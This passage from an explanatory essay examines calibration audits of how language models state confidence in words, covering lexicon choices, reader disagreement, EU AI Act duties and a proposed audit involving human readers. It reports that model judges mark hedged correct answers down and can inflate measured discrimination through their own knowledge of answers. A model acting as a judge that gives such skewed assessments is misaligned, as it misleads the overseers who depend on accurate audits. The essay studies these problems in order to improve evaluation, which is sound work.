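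Eikema and colleagues suggest that a model could also adapt its words to each user, using its numerical confidence to choose hedges that match how that person understands them. The person could then understand the model's confidence as intended, if the system had enough evidence of how they read the words. But other people might misread the same text. If the model writes "likely" because the property manager reads it as 60%, and the manager forwards the answer to a lawyer who reads it as 80%, the lawyer will overestimate the model's confidence.

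## What this means for calibration audits

A calibration audit tests whether the confidence a model expresses matches how often it is right. If the model writes "likely" instead of giving a percentage, the auditor has to choose a number for the word before scoring the answer, and that choice can determine whether the model passes.

### One set of answers, several verdicts

Suppose a model marks 100 answers "very likely", 100 "likely" and 100 "roughly even chance", and gets 87, 68 and 50 of them right, respectively. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) for five ways of turning the words into percentages. The climate panel's values are for its nearest equivalent terms, and Kucharski's are for "highly likely", "likely" and "about even".

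| Source of the values | "very likely" | "likely" | "roughly even chance" | ECE in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoints of the US intelligence ranges | 87.5 | 67.5 | 50 | 0.3 |
| Midpoints of the climate panel's ranges | 95 | 83 | 49.5 | 7.8 |
| Averages from Kucharski's quiz | 85.3 | 72.6 | 50 | 2.1 |
| Averages from an invented group of readers | 80 | 75 | 60 | 8.0 |
| The model's accuracy on these same answers | 87 | 68 | 50 | 0 |

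An auditor who tolerates an error of up to 5 points would pass this model using the intelligence lexicon's values and fail it using the climate panel's, although both lexicons are official and the model's answers are the same. The invented readers take "roughly even chance" to mean a higher probability than most real people do, so the gap between lexicon and readers may be smaller in practice for these three phrases. It could be larger for "realistic possibility" or "unlikely".

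Discrimination is much less sensitive to the conversion. The phrases are in the same order in every row, so the AUC is always 0.69. An overseer who only wants to know which answers to check first can mostly ignore the choice of values, but the choice matters to an overseer who has to decide whether a "likely" answer is good enough to use unchecked.

The 0.3 in the first row is also partly luck. With 100 answers per phrase, a model whose true accuracy exactly matched the intelligence midpoints would still score about 3.5 points on average, because the number of correct answers varies by chance. Reducing this noise to 1 point takes about 1,200 answers per phrase.

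### Which question each conversion answers

Comparing a model's phrases with an official lexicon shows whether the model follows a published rule. This is the right test for an intelligence agency whose analysts and customers have the same table, or for a developer who trained a model on one. It provides little evidence about how readers who have never seen the table interpret the phrases. An auditor can also ignore the midpoints and check only whether the accuracy for each phrase falls inside its range. The model in the example then passes on all three phrases under the intelligence standard but fails on "very likely" under the climate panel's, which requires at least 90%.

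Average human ratings show whether a typical reader would infer roughly the right probability. This is the better thing to measure in an audit meant to protect users, provided the raters resemble those users.

A lexicon learned from the model's own accuracy shows whether the model's confidence words carry information, even if only the auditor can decode them. The auditor has to learn the values on one set of answers and test them on another, because otherwise the error is zero by construction, as in the last row. The values also transfer poorly to other datasets, because they partly reflect how hard the questions were. Liu, Zong and colleagues found that a marker's accuracy rose and fell with the model's overall accuracy on a dataset, with an average correlation of 0.76.

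*Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (Wang, Lam and colleagues, 2024) compared two of these approaches on real models. The models answered science questions (SciQ) and questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), and picked a phrase to describe their confidence in each answer. In one comparison, the phrases and their values came from a survey of 123 people; in the other, GPT-4o made up both.

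| Model | SciQ, survey values | SciQ, GPT-4o's values | TruthfulQA, survey values | TruthfulQA, GPT-4o's values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.44 | 0.30 |

Calibration error was much lower with GPT-4o's lexicon for all three models, but the two lists contained different phrases, so the conversion can't explain the whole difference. Wang and colleagues conclude that letting the model rely on its own perception of the phrases is more effective, which is true if effectiveness means lower calibration error. But a user who reads "highly likely" doesn't know what probability GPT-4o assigned to it, so the lower error helps that user only if their reading matches GPT-4o's.

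The remaining approach is to have a language model rate how confident the text sounds, as Yona and colleagues did with their decisiveness scores. These ratings substitute for human ones, so they are only as good as their agreement with people. On the rated sentences that Tao and colleagues used to test their small scoring program, GPT-5 with the decisiveness prompt had a typical error of about 17 points, more than twice the program's. Scoring one benchmark this way also cost $3.12 and took over ten minutes. Averaging over many sentences partly cancels random errors, but not a consistent tendency to rate confidence too high or too low.

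*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) calls Llama 4 Maverick a reliable judge of wording because it gave stronger phrases higher scores. That is enough for measuring discrimination but not calibration, since the conversions in the first table also put the phrases in the same order, yet their errors range from 0 to 8 points.

A less obvious flaw in model judges is that their knowledge of the answers can affect their scores. Belem and colleagues found that models read the same probability word as a lower number when the statement it qualifies is false. Suppose a model attaches "likely" to everything, so that its wording carries no information. If the judge knows the answers and scores "likely" at 75 on true statements and 68 on false ones, the AUC will be 1, and the audit will attribute perfect discrimination to the model when it came entirely from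 the judge. To reduce this risk, an auditor can replace the claim with one that nobody can check, then ask the judge for a score.

The largest group of answers may contain no probability word, and the official lexicons have no entry for a plain statement. Suppose 80% of a model's plain statements are right. If an audit gives plain statements a confidence score of 100, the model appears overconfident by 20 points. If it gives them 78, the average that Tao and colleagues' raters gave one such sentence, the model appears underconfident by 2 points.

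### Why averages hide harm

Even correct average ratings leave out how much readers disagree. The Brier score shows what this costs. Take all the answers marked with one phrase and let $a$ be the share that are right. Each reader assigns some probability $p$, and $y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If a reader's $p$ doesn't depend on whether the particular answer is right, then

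$$\begin{aligned}
E[(p-y)^2] &= E[p^2] - 2a\,E[p] + a \\
&= a(1-a) + (\bar p - a)^2 + \text{Var}(p)
\end{aligned}$$

where $\bar p$ is the average reading. The second line follows because $E[p^2]$ equals $\bar p^2 + \text{Var}(p)$. The first term is the loss that remains even if everyone reads the phrase perfectly, the second comes from the average reader being off, and the third from readers differing. An audit based on average ratings sees only the second.

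In the example, readers take "very likely" to mean 80% on average, but the answers are right 87% of the time, so this bias adds 0.07², or 0.0049, to the loss. If readings have a standard deviation of 15 points, disagreement among readers adds 0.15², or 0.0225, more than four times as much. Correcting the average would not reduce the loss from disagreement.

Fifteen points is a bit high for this phrase. The standard deviation for "highly likely" in Kucharski's quiz was 10.9 points, which adds 0.012, still more than twice what the bias adds. The standard deviation for "unlikely" in Wintle and colleagues' experiment was 20.7 points, which adds 0.043. Some of this spread comes from people rounding or misreading the question, so the true disagreement is probably somewhat smaller.

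Misreading a confidence phrase can lead to worse decisions. The property manager should skip the 15-minute check when an answer is more than 70% likely to be correct. Skipping it on a "very likely" answer is right, because that loses only 6.5 minutes on average. If every reader took the phrase to mean 80%, they would all skip the check, and the 7-point misreading would do no harm. But if readings follow a bell curve around 80% with a standard deviation of 15 points, about a quarter of readers would put the phrase below 70%, check anyway, and waste an average of 8.5 minutes per answer. For "roughly even chance", readers should check, and the average reading of 60% would lead them to do so. But with the same spread, about a quarter would read the phrase as more than 70%, skip the check, and lose an average of 10 minutes each time.

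Disagreement isn't always harmful. Some readers give a lower number because they know the subject and can see the answer is wrong. In that case $p$ does depend on $y$, and the expected score improves by twice the covariance of $p$ and $y$. An auditor who treated all variation as error would penalise a model for having expert readers.

Wang and colleagues' method accounts for the spread of readings by representing each phrase as a Beta distribution fitted to the survey answers. It then divides each of the model's answers among the confidence bins that the phrase's distribution covers. If a model used only one phrase, this version of ECE would equal the average distance between the model's accuracy and an individual reading. With a standard deviation of 15 points, that is about 12 points, even when the average reading matches the accuracy and ordinary ECE is zero. If a model uses several phrases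 whose distributions overlap, high readings of one fall into the same bins as low readings of another, so errors can still cancel.

They also used the method to audit radiologists. They compared 2,662 chest X-ray reports from a Boston hospital with CT scans that the same patients had within 12 hours, treating the more detailed CT scans as the truth. The radiologists were underconfident about common findings such as collapsed lung tissue and overconfident about ambiguous ones such as infection, and individual radiologists had their own patterns. The method turns these results into specific advice, such as writing "may" instead of "likely" in some reports of fluid in the lungs.

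The values for the phrases came from a survey of 142 radiologists. Radiologists write these reports, but the doctors who act on them are often in other specialties. The audit therefore tests whether radiologists use the phrases as other radiologists understand them, which could differ from how a ward doctor understands "likely".

### Model judges mark hedged answers down

Auditors also have to decide which answers are right. They often use a language model for this too, and hedges in the answers can affect its marking.

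Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, tested five models on 2,000 answers to factual questions. Each judge saw the question, a reference answer and the answer to mark. The researchers made a version of each answer with a hedge and another with an expression of certainty, leaving the content alone. These are the shares of GPT-4's right answers that each judge accepted:

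| Judge | Plain | Hedged | Emphatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 90.1% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 91.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 94.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 77.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% | 86.5% |

People barely reacted to the hedges. Nine annotators marked 100 answers in one of three versions (plain, emphatic or hedged), and their accuracy was 87.3% for plain and emphatic answers and 87.0% for hedged ones.

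The judges' treatment of hedged answers is partly defensible, because one of the study's hedges is "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", and some marking schemes count an answer that opens like that as a refusal. The effect on an audit is still serious, because it makes hedges look more informative than they are. A model that hedged at random would seem to have hedged its weaker answers. For example, 50 of the 100 "roughly even chance" answers are right. At GPT-4o's rates for hedged answers, the judge would accept about 37 of the right ones and 6 of the wrong ones, for a measured accuracy of 43%. If the same answers had no hedge, it would accept 46 and 9, for 55%.

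The bias also affects comparisons between models. When Llama-3-70B chose between answers from GPT-4o and the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, it preferred GPT-4o's 58.6% of the time. Adding hedges to GPT-4o's answers reduced this to 22.8%. A developer who selects models this way would favor those that hedge less.

In later tests, the effect is mostly smaller in stronger models. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, rewrote 351 pairs of answers so that the worse one sounded assertive and the better one didn't. This overturned 35% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's originally correct verdicts, 10% of o4-mini's and 6% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. It overturned 68% for Prometheus, a small model trained as a judge. The figures for o4-mini and Claude may be mostly noise, since a judge sometimes changes its verdict when given the same pair again. Hedging also counted against people in *I Think,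 Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), where models judging job interviews scored hedged answers lower than confident ones with equivalent content.

None of these studies covers the judges that auditors would use today. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested current models such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 for nine biases, and subtracted the changes of verdict that occur when a judge sees the same prompt again. Earlier judges were known to change their verdicts when two answers swapped places, but current models hardly did, so results from 2024 may not carry over. When the better answer had an emotional tone, though, the accuracy of a typical cheaper judge that returns only a probability fell from 99% to 42%. The study didn't test whether hedging biases judges. An auditor can avoid depending on whether it does by removing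 the hedges before marking and having people mark a sample.

### What developers report

Calibration figures in developers' reports can measure a model's internal confidence rather than the confidence it expresses in words. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared the probabilities the model assigned to multiple-choice answers with how often those answers were right. The match was close before the training that turned the model into an assistant, and worse afterwards. OpenAI's tests of whether GPT-6.2 Astra mentions obstacles do examine what the model writes, but they don't measure what a supervisor believes after reading it.

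Error rates can be just as hard to interpret. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should count confident errors separately from wrong answers in which the model says it is unsure, because a confident error gives the reader no cue to check. They reviewed 91 papers on hallucination, the usual term for a model's false statements, and only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought the two should be separated, but only four said they had done this in their own work. Kim, Gal and colleagues also re-evaluated 14 methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations, and found that the detection methods flagged expressions of uncertainty more often than confident errors. A good overall detection rate could therefore come largely from catching answers in which the model had already said it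 was unsure.

Their split clearly improves on a single error rate, but it is still coarse. It treats any response without explicit uncertainty as confident and doesn't distinguish "very likely" from "possibly". A more useful report would list how often the model uses each common phrase, how often it is right when it does, and how readers interpret the phrase. It would list the same things for unhedged answers.

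### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act comes close to requiring evidence about readers, though only for high-risk systems, such as those employers use to screen job applicants. Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for the organisations deploying them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system must be able to interpret its output correctly and remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and providers must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use.

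These duties were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems. An amendment has postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date is for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. An ordinary chatbot that answers a question about a lease would normally fall outside the high-risk category.

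None of the three articles mentions calibration or requires a test with readers. A provider might declare only the percentage of answers that are correct. But it probably couldn't show that overseers interpret "likely" correctly without asking at least some of them what they think it means. Directive 203 has the same gap for intelligence analysts.

### An audit that includes readers

Evaluations have generally tested hedging, stated confidence and refusals to answer separately, as Cerda-Mardini and colleagues point out. An audit of the whole path from model to decision could work like this:

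1. Collect answers to questions that real users ask, with the model's ordinary settings and no request to hedge.
2. Estimate the model's internal confidence in each answer.
3. Remove the hedges and have specialists mark the answers right or wrong.
4. Show the original answers to people from the intended audience, and ask how likely each is to be right and whether they would accept, check or reject it.
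5. Show other readers the same answers without the hedge, and a further group the same answers with a percentage in its place.

The last step separates the effect of the hedge from everything else in the answer. If readers give the same estimates with and without "likely", the word has no effect on them, even if its average rating matches the accuracy. The percentage version shows how much a clearer statement would reduce disagreement.

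Measuring readers' interpretations, the model's internal confidence and accuracy on the same answers helps locate the source of an error. For example, readers might take "likely" to mean 75% when the answers are right 60% of the time. If internal confidence is also 60%, the model's estimate is right but its wording is too strong. If internal confidence is 75%, the wording conveys the estimate well, but the estimate is too high. An audit that compared only wording with accuracy would report the same 15-point error in both cases.

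To measure decisions, Ibrahim and colleagues recommend plotting how often people rely on answers against how often the answers are correct, planting errors, and recording whether people check. Agreement alone overstates reliance, so researchers sometimes ask for the person's own answer first and count how often they switch. This measures reliance more cleanly, but the task is less natural, since people rarely answer a question before asking a chatbot about it. Comparing the groups with and without the hedge avoids the need to ask first.

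This audit would cost about $12,400 at $40 an hour, compared with about $3 for having GPT-5 rate the wording of one benchmark. Specialists would have to mark 4,800 answers (1,200 for each of three phrases and 1,200 without a hedge), which would take 160 hours at two minutes each. About 100 readers per version are enough to estimate an average reading to within 3 points if the standard deviation is 15. With three versions and half an hour per reader, that adds 150 hours. The total is small next to the cost of developing a major model, but too much to repeat for every minor update. A developer could run the full audit for each new model and each important audience, and use a small program trained on the human ratings in between. Rare phrases will never reach 1,200 examples, so the auditor would have to group them.

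The main objection is that readers interpret confidence words too differently for any single standard to work. If one person reads "likely" as 60% and another as 85%, no accuracy rate can match both readings, and it seems unfair to fail a developer because the public disagrees. A published lexicon at least gives everyone the same target.

Developers are partly responsible for the disagreement, though, because it depends on the wording. The spread of answers in Kucharski's quiz would add 0.001 to the Brier score for "about even" and 0.042 for "realistic possibility". Readers' interpretations were also closer to the official meaning when Wintle and colleagues put the range in brackets after the word. The same readers would understand a model better if it chose clearer phrases, or added a figure when a decision depended on the probability.

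The objection that one pass mark won't suit everyone is correct. The same text could be clear to intelligence analysts and misleading to patients, so auditors should say which audience their results apply to. They could also report the share of readers who made the right choice at a given threshold. In the property manager example, this is the share who checked answers with confidence below 70% and skipped the rest. Readers can make the right choice without agreeing on a number for "likely", as long as they place it on the correct side of the threshold.
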